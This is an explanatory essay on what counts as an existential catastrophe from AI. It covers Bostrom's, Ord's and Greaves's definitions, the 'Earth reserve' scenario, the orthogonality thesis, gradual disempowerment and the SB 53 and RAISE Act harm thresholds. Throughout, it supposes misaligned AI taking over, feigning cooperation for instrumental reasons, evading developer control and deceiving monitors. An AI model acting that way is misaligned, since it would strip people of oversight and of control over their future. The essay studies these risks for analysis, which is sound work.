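# What counts as an existential catastrophe from AI, and whether AIs with almost any goal would expand across the cosmos

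## What is being asked, and what does a reader need to know first?

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys most of the value, or potential value, of the future of humanity and its descendants. An existential risk is the risk of such an event. Human extinction is the usual example of an existential catastrophe. *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, by the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), lists nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and advanced artificial intelligence among the possible causes. Unlike the other two, AI could go on acting after the catastrophe, on Earth and far beyond it.

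Some of the outcomes this makes possible are hard to classify. In one, which we can call the Earth reserve, a powerful AI takes control of the world but then leaves people alone, and humanity survives in comfort on Earth permanently. Meanwhile, the AI sends out machines that turn everything else it can reach, billions of galaxies, into things of no value, such as computers calculating digits of a number that nobody will ever read. Nobody dies or suffers in this outcome, so it is unclear whether anything terrible has happened.

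The Earth reserve has no obvious victim, since its inhabitants might live longer and better than people do today. One possible complaint is that humans or their descendants never build the lives and societies they might have built elsewhere. Another is that the AI, rather than the inhabitants, now decides what becomes of them. This is called disempowerment, humanity's loss of control over its own future, whether or not anyone dies. *Existential catastrophe*, a short reference entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, allows for a catastrophe without deaths, on the ground that humanity could survive indefinitely and still fall short of its potential. How far short humanity falls in the Earth reserve depends on how much of its potential lay beyond Earth.

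### Four test cases

Accounts of AI disaster usually don't distinguish harm to living humans from loss of the cosmos. The cosmos here means the reachable universe, which is everywhere that something leaving Earth now could ever get to, given the speed of light and cosmic expansion. The Earth reserve and three other imagined outcomes show that one loss can happen without the other.

| Test case | What happens to humans | What happens to the rest of the reachable universe |
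|---|---|---|
| Extinction with expansion | The AI kills them all | The AI turns it into things of no value |
| Earth reserve | They live comfortably on Earth for good | The AI turns it into things of no value |
| Good successors | They are gone | The AI fills it with beings whose lives go well |
| Extinction without expansion | The AI causes their extinction | Nothing: the AI stops, and the cosmos stays as it was |

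Extinction with expansion is the familiar story, but it combines human deaths with the loss of the cosmos, so we can't tell from it which loss makes it so bad. Without the deaths, it becomes the Earth reserve. In extinction without expansion, an AI kills everyone but doesn't spread into space. It might, for instance, release an engineered disease and then shut down because it has no further use for anything. Whether the cosmos is then lost is debatable. No descendant of humanity will ever use it, but another intelligent species might evolve on Earth and reach the stars, which an expanding AI would already have taken.

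In the good successors case, humans are gone and the galaxies are full of good lives. The case doesn't specify how humans disappeared. The AI may have killed them, or they may have had fewer and fewer children over many generations until none were left, and a person who objects to killing will see a large difference between the two. It also matters who counts as "us". The philosopher Toby Ord, in a passage quoted in the forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity*, takes "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. The successors also don't have to be the AI itself. Greaves considers an AI that is not sentient, meaning that it has no experiences and nothing can go well or badly for it, but that creates many other beings whose lives go well.

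All four descriptions stipulate what has value. An observer of a real galaxy full of computers would first have to find out whether anything inside them had experiences, and might not be able to tell the worthless machinery in the Earth reserve description from a civilization of digital minds.

### Goals, misalignment and superintelligence

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve a final goal. The legal scholar John Danaher, in the blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), describes final goals as an agent's reason for being, to which it tailors everything else it does. When the agent is an AI, "wants" means that the system reliably picks actions that bring the thing about. It doesn't imply that the system feels anything.

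The standard illustration comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagines in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) an AI whose only final goal is to calculate the decimal places of pi. The digits never end, so the AI never finishes. Electricity and computer chips would help it calculate, so getting them would become an instrumental goal. We can tell the two kinds of goal apart by imagining that the thing pursued stopped being useful. If the AI found a way to compute without electricity, it would stop seeking power stations, but it would keep calculating digits even if they were useful for nothing. The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that agents with a wide range of final goals would pursue some of the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources.

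An AI can also behave well for instrumental reasons. The pi calculator might help people for years because they keep it running. Bostrom points out that its behavior would change at once if destroying humanity would let it calculate more digits than cooperating would. Someone who saw only the helpful years could not easily tell whether it helped people for their own sake or as a means to another goal.

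A misaligned AI is an AI system whose goals differ from what its developers or humanity would want. It need not be hostile to anyone. An AI that aims only to calculate pi is misaligned because its goal doesn't include people's welfare. The definition says "or" because an AI could also faithfully serve a developer who wants to rule the world, in which case its goals would match the developer's but conflict with everyone else's. A misaligned AI is not necessarily dangerous on a large scale, since one that calculates pi but has little power would only waste some electricity.

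The danger in the test cases comes from combining misalignment with superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at almost every kind of thinking and planning. No AI has reached that level. But in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported that a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic had used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Mills also reported that insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI describe such models as difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, the heads of OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer,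 Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that because of uncertainties about alignment, we must avoid recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) without human oversight.

Each test case also assumes that the AI gets its way. An agent in that position is called a singleton, meaning a single decision-maker at the highest level with no serious rival. A world government with no challengers would also be a singleton. A superintelligence that shared the world with equals would not be one. It might have to bargain or fight, and it might reach a distant galaxy and find that a competitor already held it. Bostrom concedes that nobody fully understands how the possibility of such rivals would change a superintelligence's reasons for acting.

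### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. It contradicts many people's first reaction to the pi calculator, which is that nothing clever enough to take over galaxies would be foolish enough to use them to compute digits. "Orthogonal" means at right angles. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other, on which nearly every point stands for an agent that could exist.

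Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out the means to an end. This skill can serve any end. A chess program, for example, searches through possible moves and scores the positions they lead to. If a programmer reverses the scores, the program will search just as well for the quickest way to lose.

The word "almost" covers a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. A goal also has to be connected to how a system makes decisions before it counts as that system's goal, and this takes some processing power. A mind that urgently wanted to be stupid and could rewrite itself would probably not stay intelligent for long. None of these exceptions rules out a highly intelligent system whose goal is to calculate pi.

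A deeper objection comes from moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks of them. Perhaps a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover those facts and come to care about them. One reply goes back to David Hume, who held that a belief never moves anyone to act without an accompanying desire. If Hume was right, an AI could know everything about morality and not care about it. Bostrom's position could hold even if Hume was wrong, as long as some desires were strong enough to override the pull of moral beliefs, or an agent could be superb at planning without ever arriving at those beliefs.

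Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except those that fall on a Tuesday. Offered a choice between agony next Tuesday and the mildest pain on any other day, he always takes the agony. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Yet the man could plan his week around it with great skill, and he would then be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

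This defense succeeds partly because it defines "intelligence" narrowly, and a critic may feel that this leaves out the interesting question. The narrow definition is the right one for prediction, because what an AI can do to the world depends on how well it plans, whether or not a philosopher would call it rational. The defense shows only that intelligence by itself doesn't guarantee that superintelligences would care about morality, not that actual ones would be indifferent to it.

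Other writers have defended the thesis or looked for weaknesses in it. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, first arguing that superintelligent agents with almost any goals can exist. One of his examples is AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that nobody could build because it would need unlimited computing power. He argues that physically possible agents could have arbitrary goals too. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, examines the theory from four directions, including moral realism and what he calls "the messy case of human motivations". The messiness is a fair worry because people, the most intelligent agents anyone has studied, do not seem to have one fixed final goal. Bostrom himself mentions people who do not yet care much about children but decide to have one, expecting to love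 it for its own sake later. Danaher notes that Bostrom's argument supposes only that an AI *could* have stable and overwhelming final goals. Unlike the pi calculator, a real AI might not have one fixed final goal.

The orthogonality thesis is about which AIs could exist, which is very different from which AIs developers are likely to build. Bostrom warns in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal. He also guesses that an AI whose only goal is to calculate pi would be easier to build than one with humanlike values. He made that guess about engineering in 2012, and it looks less secure now that developers train their systems on enormous quantities of human writing instead of typing in a goal. Such training might leave an AI with values close to human ones, a distorted version of them, or goals nobody has thought of, and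 the thesis is compatible with all three.

### Two independent questions

This topic raises a question about value and a question about prediction. The value question is which outcomes count as existential catastrophes, including whether the Earth reserve or good successors would count. The prediction question is which outcomes a powerful AI would bring about, and in particular whether AIs with almost any final goal would expand across the cosmos. Bostrom similarly sets aside whether a system's behavior would be rational or morally justifiable and asks what the system would do.

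Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the other. Someone may believe that the Earth reserve would be among the worst things that could happen, and also that no AI would bother to bring it about. Someone else may be sure that a superintelligence would spread to every galaxy within reach, and see nothing to regret in this as long as people on Earth were well, because using lifeless rock harms nobody. The orthogonality thesis bears only on the prediction question, since it is about which goals an AI might have, not whether the results would be good or bad.

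Two forecasters can give different figures for the existential risk from AI because they disagree about what counts as an existential catastrophe or about what AIs will do. Suppose, with invented figures, that both see a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone and a separate 20 percent chance that it sets up an Earth reserve. If one counts both outcomes as existential catastrophes and the other counts only extinction, the first will put the risk at 30 percent and the second at 10 percent. Experiments on AI systems couldn't resolve this difference, because the forecasters already agree about what an AI will do. If they instead both counted the Earth reserve but disagreed about whether a superintelligence would expand, they would need evidence about how AIs behave.

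## How is existential catastrophe defined?

The concept of existential catastrophe has covered more than human extinction from the start, though many people use the term to mean only that. It goes back to *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which defined an existential risk as the risk of an outcome that would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second condition includes disasters that leave people alive, but it is unclear what the potential is for and how much of it must be lost.

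### From Bostrom to Ord

Bostrom reached the 2002 definition by sorting risks according to how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is personal and endurable, and a fatal car crash is personal and terminal. A lifetime in prison also counts as terminal, because it leaves a person alive but with little chance of the life they hoped for. An existential risk is global and terminal. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible but endurable for humanity as a whole, which could eventually recover.

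Superintelligence appears in more than one of the paper's categories. Given a mathematical problem, it might turn the solar system into a calculating device and kill the person who asked. Bostrom puts this among the "bangs", or sudden extinctions. A superintelligence that takes over and pursues faulty goals can also produce a "shriek", in which an advanced civilization arises but achieves only a very narrow part of what is possible and desirable. Whether an outcome is a shriek therefore depends on what we call desirable. If a desirable future has to include as many as possible of the people alive now, even a smooth transition to an advanced civilization would be a disaster if it took eighty years, since most of them would be dead by then. Bostrom noticed this consequence but left open what should count as desirable.

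The most quoted definition comes from *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013), which describes an existential risk as one that threatens the "premature extinction" of the intelligent life that began on Earth, or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential" for desirable development. The word "premature" excludes the eventual extinction that physics makes inevitable. If humanity's descendants fulfill much of their potential before the universe runs down, Bostrom calls that an existential success. Because the lost potential is for "desirable" development, a civilization could keep growing richer and more powerful and still suffer an existential catastrophe, if it could no longer do much good with its wealth.

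The 2013 paper also uses the idea of technological maturity to divide existential catastrophes into four classes. A civilization is technologically mature when its productivity and its control over nature are close to the maximum feasible.

| Class | What happens | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | An engineered disease kills everyone |
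| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | Civilization collapses for good, levels off, or keeps collapsing and recovering |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a way that yields little of the possible value and that nobody can put right | Machines without consciousness replace biological minds |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects and later loses them permanently | Hostile extraterrestrials conquer a flourishing civilization |

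Whether humanity has died out or stagnated is a factual matter, but we can't recognize the other two classes without some view of what is valuable. This mixture has the odd result that every premature extinction counts, even one that is fairly benign under some theory of value, while a mature civilization counts only if it has turned out badly. Bostrom accepts this and says that the definition doesn't make every existential catastrophe bad. One might even be welcome if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain to happen.

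Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, which arguably includes an AI. If it does, the Earth reserve would be a flawed realization, because a technologically mature AI fills the cosmos with worthless things. If we consider only the humans, who never get beyond Earth, it resembles permanent stagnation. Either way, it fits the definition as long as most of the value at stake lay beyond Earth.

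In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) shortened the definition to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This wording omits extinction because an extinct humanity has no potential left. It also omits "permanent", although Greaves notes that Ord still intends it. Ord sorts existential catastrophes by the outcome they lock in: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or a dystopia in which civilization survives in a terrible form.

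Such a dystopia need not look like a disaster to the people in it. The research group Convergence Analysis quotes several of Ord's examples in its comparison of all three definitions. In one, people deliberately replace themselves with machines that can't feel, not realizing that the machines are much less valuable. Ord would even count an irreversible decision to give up technological progress, if humanity's potential far exceeds its present state. He compares it to parents choosing not to educate a child, who doesn't suffer at once but may lose most of what life could have offered.

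Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague. He says both that the greater part of humanity's potential must be gone and that very little can remain, but a loss of 60 percent would meet the first standard and not the second. Convergence Analysis would remove this ambiguity by adding "the vast majority of" to Ord's definition. Smaller permanent losses would then belong to a separate category, though they might still be very important.

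### Extinction, and value lost in fact

Greaves sorts the possible definitions into four approaches, based on extinction, value actually lost, expected value lost, and potential lost. The simplest definition is that an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species. But humans will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, and an extinction at the last possible moment is not a catastrophe in any sense that could guide a decision.

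Greaves therefore adds "premature", as Bostrom did, and makes two other changes. The definition shouldn't depend on our biological species surviving, since our descendants might evolve into a different one without anything going wrong. It also shouldn't depend on people staying on Earth, since they might live equally well elsewhere. Her definition is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. Bostrom's wording doesn't include "sentient", which means that humanity could count as extinct even if an AI without experiences survived.

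Even the repaired definition is too narrow. It leaves out a nuclear war that permanently reduces the survivors to subsistence, and a permanent worldwide dictatorship. It can also put the catastrophe at the wrong moment. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) describes an inescapable totalitarian regime that rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone starves. If only extinction counts, the eruption is the existential catastrophe, even though most of the damage was done when the regime took control.

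The next approach defines an existential catastrophe as an event that actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value by what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. This measure leaves out any good that would exist anyway, such as the pleasures of aliens whom humans never meet.

Greaves tests this definition with the example of someone who helps a pedestrian across a road. Small acts affect who meets whom, and so which people are later born. Suppose this act leads, in that way, to a permanent dictatorship a century later. Under the definition, helping the pedestrian was then an existential catastrophe, which sounds absurd. Greaves thinks we could accept this result because it gives no one a reason to stop helping pedestrians. Nobody could have foreseen the dictatorship, and refusing to help was just as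 likely to lead to one.

Counting only harm that is part of the event itself, as the deaths in a tsunami are part of the tsunami, would exclude extinction and permanent dictatorship, because most of what they destroy lies in the distant future. To avoid the absurdity, Greaves instead requires a reasonably predictable connection between the event and the loss. Once predictability matters, it is more natural to define the catastrophe by expected value from the beginning.

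### Expected value and the threshold

Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed defining existential catastrophe as the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. They saw a problem with the word "permanent" in Bostrom's definition. A totalitarian regime might leave humanity only a slight chance of escape. If the regime's arrival isn't an existential catastrophe, the definition leaves out the sort of thing we should try to prevent. If it is one, and humanity later escapes, the loss wasn't permanent. Expected value avoids this problem because it can fall a long way even when some chance of recovery remains.

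Greaves turns this idea into an inequality. In slightly simplified notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if:

E[V] − E[V given C] > α × (E[V] − E[V given X])

V is the value of the whole course of the world. E[V] is its expected value before we suppose that C happens, and E[V given C] is its expected value once we do, so the left side is the expected loss from C. X is the immediate, painless extinction of humanity, so the part in parentheses is the expected value of humanity's continued existence. The fraction α (alpha) is how much of this value must be lost for C to count as an existential catastrophe, and it is less than 1. Greaves suggests 90 percent but says 50 percent would also be reasonable. She doesn't mind that the number is somewhat arbitrary, since the concept itself is vague.

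Suppose that the future is worth 100 units in expectation, and that immediate extinction would reduce this to 0. An AI then takes over the world, leaving a 30 percent chance that humanity fully recovers and a 70 percent chance that the future is worth no more than if humanity had gone extinct. The expected value is now 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 = 30 units, a loss of 70. The takeover is an existential catastrophe if α is 50 percent, since the loss exceeds 50 units, but not if α is 90 percent, since the loss would then have to exceed 90.

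The result also depends on what happens if humanity doesn't recover. If people lived on in modest comfort worth 20 units, the expected value after the takeover would be 44, and the loss of 56 would only just pass the lower threshold. If they lived in misery worth −50 units, which is worse than extinction, the expected value would be −5, and the loss of 105 would pass both thresholds.

Because the inequality compares differences, value that exists either way cancels out. If happy aliens in a distant galaxy added 1,000 units to every possible future, neither side would change. A definition based on the proportion of all value in the universe would have the strange result that, with enough happy aliens, even human extinction would count as a very small loss.

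The inequality presupposes that humanity's future is worth having. Some people doubt this because they give great weight to suffering or the harm humans do to other animals. If they expect the future to be worse than extinction, the right side becomes negative, and even an event that makes no difference satisfies the inequality. Greaves acknowledges that such people would need a different benchmark. They could still use the concept, since they might well regard a permanent dictatorship as a catastrophe.

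Humanity can also suffer more than one existential catastrophe. Suppose that a regime leaves a 10 percent chance of escape, which reduces the expected value from 100 units to 10. If the escape route later closes, the remaining 10 units are lost. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count both events, because each destroys a large fraction of the expected value that remained. If humanity escapes instead, the expected value rises again. They call a gain this large an existential eucatastrophe, and suggest the origin of life as a probable example.

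### News of a catastrophe and causes of one

"Given C" in the inequality could mean either conditioning on C or counterfactually imaging on C. In conditioning, we treat C as evidence and update our other beliefs, including beliefs about the past. In imaging, we imagine C happening and change only what C would cause. For example, a falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm, so conditioning on it makes a storm more likely. But pushing the needle down doesn't cause a storm, so imaging on a lower needle leaves the chance of a storm unchanged.

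Greaves shows why this matters with a case called Secret lock-in. A dictatorship takes over the world, and a resistance movement hopes to overthrow it. Powerful AI has made the regime permanent, but only its inner circle knows. One day everyone else finds out. It seems natural to say that the catastrophe happened when the dictatorship took over, and that people only learned of it later.

Suppose that before the discovery, the evidence gave people an 80 percent chance of overthrowing the regime. Let the future be worth 100 units if they succeed and 0 if they fail, so that its expected value is 80. When we condition on the discovery, we learn that the regime is permanent, and the expected value falls to 0. The discovery would therefore count as an existential catastrophe. When we use imaging, we ask what the discovery would bring about, and it wouldn't make the regime any more permanent than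 it already was. The 80 percent stays on futures in which the regime can fall, only now they are futures in which people have found misleading evidence that it can't. The expected value is still 80, and the discovery doesn't count. (This assumes that the resistance would not give up in despair. If it did, the discovery would cause some real damage, and imaging would include it.)

Greaves prefers imaging for this reason, though she doesn't consider the argument decisive. Treating the discovery as a catastrophe would probably do no practical harm, since keeping people ignorant wouldn't free them. But the distinction is useful for thinking about AI. If a test showed that an AI had already escaped human control, the result would be terrible news, but it wouldn't be the catastrophe itself.

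Another way to get the intuitive answer is to use objective chances instead of probabilities based on someone's evidence. The chance of overthrowing the regime was close to zero from the day it became permanent, whatever anyone believed. These would have to be chances of the everyday kind, like the one President Kennedy meant when he put the risk of all-out nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". The chances in fundamental physics wouldn't work, because if the laws of physics are deterministic, the actual future has always had a probability of 1. Greaves thinks everyday chances could work, but she leans toward evidence-based probabilities because it is hard to say which level of description the chances should come from.

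Her own choice also has a drawback. If a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and everyone has known about it since, today's evidence already includes it. Supposing that it happened therefore changes nothing, so it seems not to count as an existential catastrophe. One answer is to judge an event by the evidence available just before it.

### Lost potential, and what "permanent" adds

Greaves's last approach is based on potential, and she asks what Bostrom and Ord could mean by the term. It might mean the best future that is still possible. Her counterexample is a dictatorship that leaves a 1 percent chance of freedom. The best possible future is as good as it was before, so by this definition no potential has been lost, yet the dictatorship is surely an existential catastrophe. Even extinction might leave this kind of potential intact, since an extremely unlikely quantum fluctuation could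 in principle recreate humanity.

Potential might instead mean the value we should expect if humanity acted as well as it could. But a permanent dictatorship is so bad partly because humanity won't act that well, and this definition leaves that out. Greaves concludes that the sensible way to measure potential is by expected value. The definitions based on potential are then equivalent to the inequality, and she prefers the term "expected value" because it is clearer.

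In less extreme cases, whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe can depend on the measure used. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a magnificent future worth 1,000 units and a 99 percent chance of a modest one worth 90. The expected value is 99.1. An event that rules out the magnificent future and guarantees the modest one reduces the expected value to 90, a loss of about 9 percent. But it reduces the value of the best possible future from 1,000 units to 90, a loss of 91 percent. The event may therefore count as an existential catastrophe when measured by the best possible future but not when measured by expected value.

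Finally, Greaves asks whether the loss must be permanent. She imagines a powerful sadist who creates an enormous number of people in the 21st century and tortures them all their lives. They outnumber everyone expected to live after 2200, but they have no descendants, and things then return to normal. Their suffering could reduce expected value as much as extinction would. Under a definition based only on the loss of expected value, this would be an existential catastrophe, even though the rest of history is unharmed.

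Greaves would exclude this case, mainly because it is unlike the dangers that worry people in practice. Her preferred definition requires a "permanent loss" of much of humanity's expected value. "Permanent" here means that prospects are worse across the whole of the future, not just for a time. It can't mean that recovery is impossible, because then the dictatorship with a possible escape would not count. Requiring permanence makes the definition less general, and someone who thought brief but enormous suffering was a realistic danger would have good reason to drop the requirement.

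### Does it have to be a single event?

Several of these definitions, including the one Greaves prefers, refer to an event, which suggests something sudden. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes Ord as saying he means "a single decisive event" and not a combination of events that is bad in sum. She calls the usual picture, in which a superintelligence causes an abrupt, large-scale disaster, the decisive hypothesis. She contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until something triggers an irreversible collapse.

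Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate almost impossible, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack that a healthier society might have survived hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, distrust prevents governments from restoring order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

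A possible objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. Interconnection explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent, and a definition like Greaves's requires both. Bostrom similarly wrote in 2013 that even a civilization destroyed by nuclear war might eventually be rebuilt, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain what would prevent recovery.

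*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose their influence without any triggering event. It argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions depend on human work. If AI does the work more cheaply, that dependence ends. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. If it also supports people who can no longer earn a living, it gains power over them as their influence declines. This could happen without any AI planning it, even if each one does what its owner asks.

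The decline could stop at what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people remain prosperous but almost all economic activity serves purposes unrelated to them. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford even necessities, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues consider relative disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fall. By Greaves's definition, it would be an existential catastrophe only if the resources humans no longer direct would produce little of value.

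A slow decline can fail to satisfy the inequality if we judge it one step at a time. Suppose each step destroys 10 percent of the remaining expected value. No single step comes near a threshold of 50 percent, but more than half of the original value is gone after seven steps, and more than 90 percent after 22. We could treat the whole decline as one long event. The version of Greaves's definition that uses objective chances handles it more neatly, because it depends on whether a large fraction of expected value disappears between two times, however far apart they are.

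Defining existential catastrophe by lost expected value can also date it much earlier than the visible damage. If the first step in a gradual process makes the rest unavoidable, nearly all the loss occurs at that step, while life still seems normal. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, Ord treats climate change this way, dating a delayed catastrophe to the point of no return. His "decisive event" therefore need not be abrupt, and his view differs less from Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis than it seems to. Bostrom's 2002 categories already included "whimpers", in which an advanced civilization gradually but irrevocably loses what we value.

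Researchers disagree about whether a slow decline would have a point of no return. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe only feedback that makes matters worse, as though people would see disaster approaching and not organize against it. Jedlička expects conflict and resistance that could divert or reverse the trend. This objection is somewhat unfair to Kulveit et al., who discuss regulation, taxes on AI revenue and cultural resistance. They expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps, because the more wealth people give up by following a rule, the stronger their incentive to get around it.

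This disagreement about what will happen affects which events count as existential catastrophes. If people had a 60 percent chance of fully reversing the decline after an early step, and failure were no worse than extinction, that step would reduce expected value by at most 40 percent, which is below even the lower threshold.

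## Must humans be harmed for an AI outcome to count?

Nobody in the Earth reserve dies, suffers or goes short of anything, so whether the scenario is an existential catastrophe depends partly on whether a catastrophe must have victims. Public warnings about AI and the laws that regulate it are mostly written as if it must. The definitions of Bostrom, Ord and Greaves don't require victims, because they concern how much value the future loses.

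### Statements and laws about deaths and damage

The best-known public warning about AI is a one-sentence statement that hundreds of experts signed in May 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and names pandemics and nuclear war as comparable dangers (quoted in full in Hadshar 2023, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*). Humanity survives in the Earth reserve, so the statement doesn't cover it. This doesn't mean the signers would welcome that outcome. Hundreds of people will only sign a warning about something they all fear, and many more people fear extinction than the loss of distant galaxies.

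People who warn about losing control of AI often warn about death too. Hadshar mentions a UK parliamentary committee that described the "existential challenge" of AI as a major threat to human life. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that competition between the United States and China could end with humans losing control of their future to AI, and that this could endanger our survival. But in the Earth reserve scenario, people lose control and survive.

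Legislators have had to be more precise. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish plans for managing "catastrophic risk". The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

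New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has almost the same definition. An earlier version set the threshold for "critical harms" at 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended text has California's threshold of more than 50 people and California's list of behaviors (New York State Legislature, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Neither law counts a fall in share value as lost property. The governor has signed the amendment, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

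An AI that set up an Earth reserve might cause a catastrophe in this legal sense, because taking over the world would require it to evade human control and might involve seizing more than $1 billion worth of factories and data centers in one incident. Any galaxies it took wouldn't count toward the $1 billion, because nobody owns them. If the AI instead escaped its developer's control, paid for its rockets and left without hurting anyone, there would be no catastrophe under either law, however far it spread. An accident that killed 51 people could qualify, though it would barely affect humanity's prospects.

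Both laws also cover one kind of incident in which nobody gets hurt. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Catastrophic risk here still means the risk of deaths and damage, so the deception counts only as a warning sign of those harms.

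These limits make sense for laws of this kind. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) explains that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. Officials can count deaths and dollar losses. Developers must report a serious incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, and they could not report the loss of value that humanity's descendants would have created over billions of years. Because legislators wrote the legal definitions for this practical purpose, the definitions give us little reason to think that an existential catastrophe must harm people.

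### The Earth reserve in numbers

Greaves's inequality compares the expected value of the future with and without an event, so we can apply it to the Earth reserve without finding a victim. Let a long, comfortable future for humanity on Earth alone be worth 1 unit, and let extinction be worth 0. Suppose that before the AI takes over, there is a 20 percent chance that humanity's descendants will settle the cosmos and an 80 percent chance that they will stay on Earth. A settled cosmos has room for vastly more lives, so let it be worth 1,000,000 units. These figures are invented, but they show how the reasoning works. The expected value before the takeover is:

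0.2 × 1,000,000 + 0.8 × 1 = 200,000.8 units

The AI then sets up the reserve. Life on Earth is as good as it would have been anyway, and everything else is worthless, so the future is worth 1 unit. The loss is 199,999.8 units, or 99.9995 percent of the expected value. This is above even the 90 percent threshold, so the Earth reserve is an existential catastrophe.

On these figures, extinction would destroy 100 percent of the expected value, only 0.0005 percentage points more than if everyone on Earth were left alive and comfortable for as long as humanity lasts. Even if the AI made life on Earth a hundred times as valuable, the loss would still be 99.95 percent. Some readers will take this as a reason to care more about the cosmos, and others as a reason to distrust the method.

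The verdict changes if we alter either the forecast or the ethics:

| Who is judging | Expected value before the takeover | Value of the reserve | Loss | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts all future lives and gives settlement a 20 percent chance | 200,000.8 | 1 | 99.9995% | Yes |
| Someone who counts all future lives and gives settlement no chance | 1 | 1 | 0% | No |
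| Someone who counts only people now alive | 1 | 1 | 0% | No |

The person who thinks humanity had no chance of settling space may agree that a settled cosmos would be wonderful, yet think the AI has taken only what humanity would never have used. This person could even be glad of the reserve if the AI protected people from wars and plagues that might otherwise have killed them.

This verdict depends on a very confident forecast that humanity won't settle the cosmos. If the chance of settlement is only 1 in 100,000, the expected value before the takeover is about 11 units, and the reserve destroys about 91 percent of it. The loss falls below 90 percent only if the chance is less than about 1 in 111,000, and below 50 percent only if it is less than about 1 in a million. Such confidence is hard to justify for anyone who thinks the Earth reserve could happen. In the reserve, an AI does spread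 across the cosmos, so physics can't be what stops humanity's descendants. They would have to be unwilling to go, or something else would have to stop them first.

A skeptic would do better to question whether a settled cosmos is worth a million units. If it is worth only 10 times as much as a good future on Earth, the expected value before the takeover is 2.8 units. The reserve then destroys 64 percent of that value, which meets a threshold of 50 percent but not one of 90 percent. If a settled cosmos is worth only twice as much, the loss is 17 percent. Someone might choose a low figure because they think each additional life of the same kind adds less value to the world.

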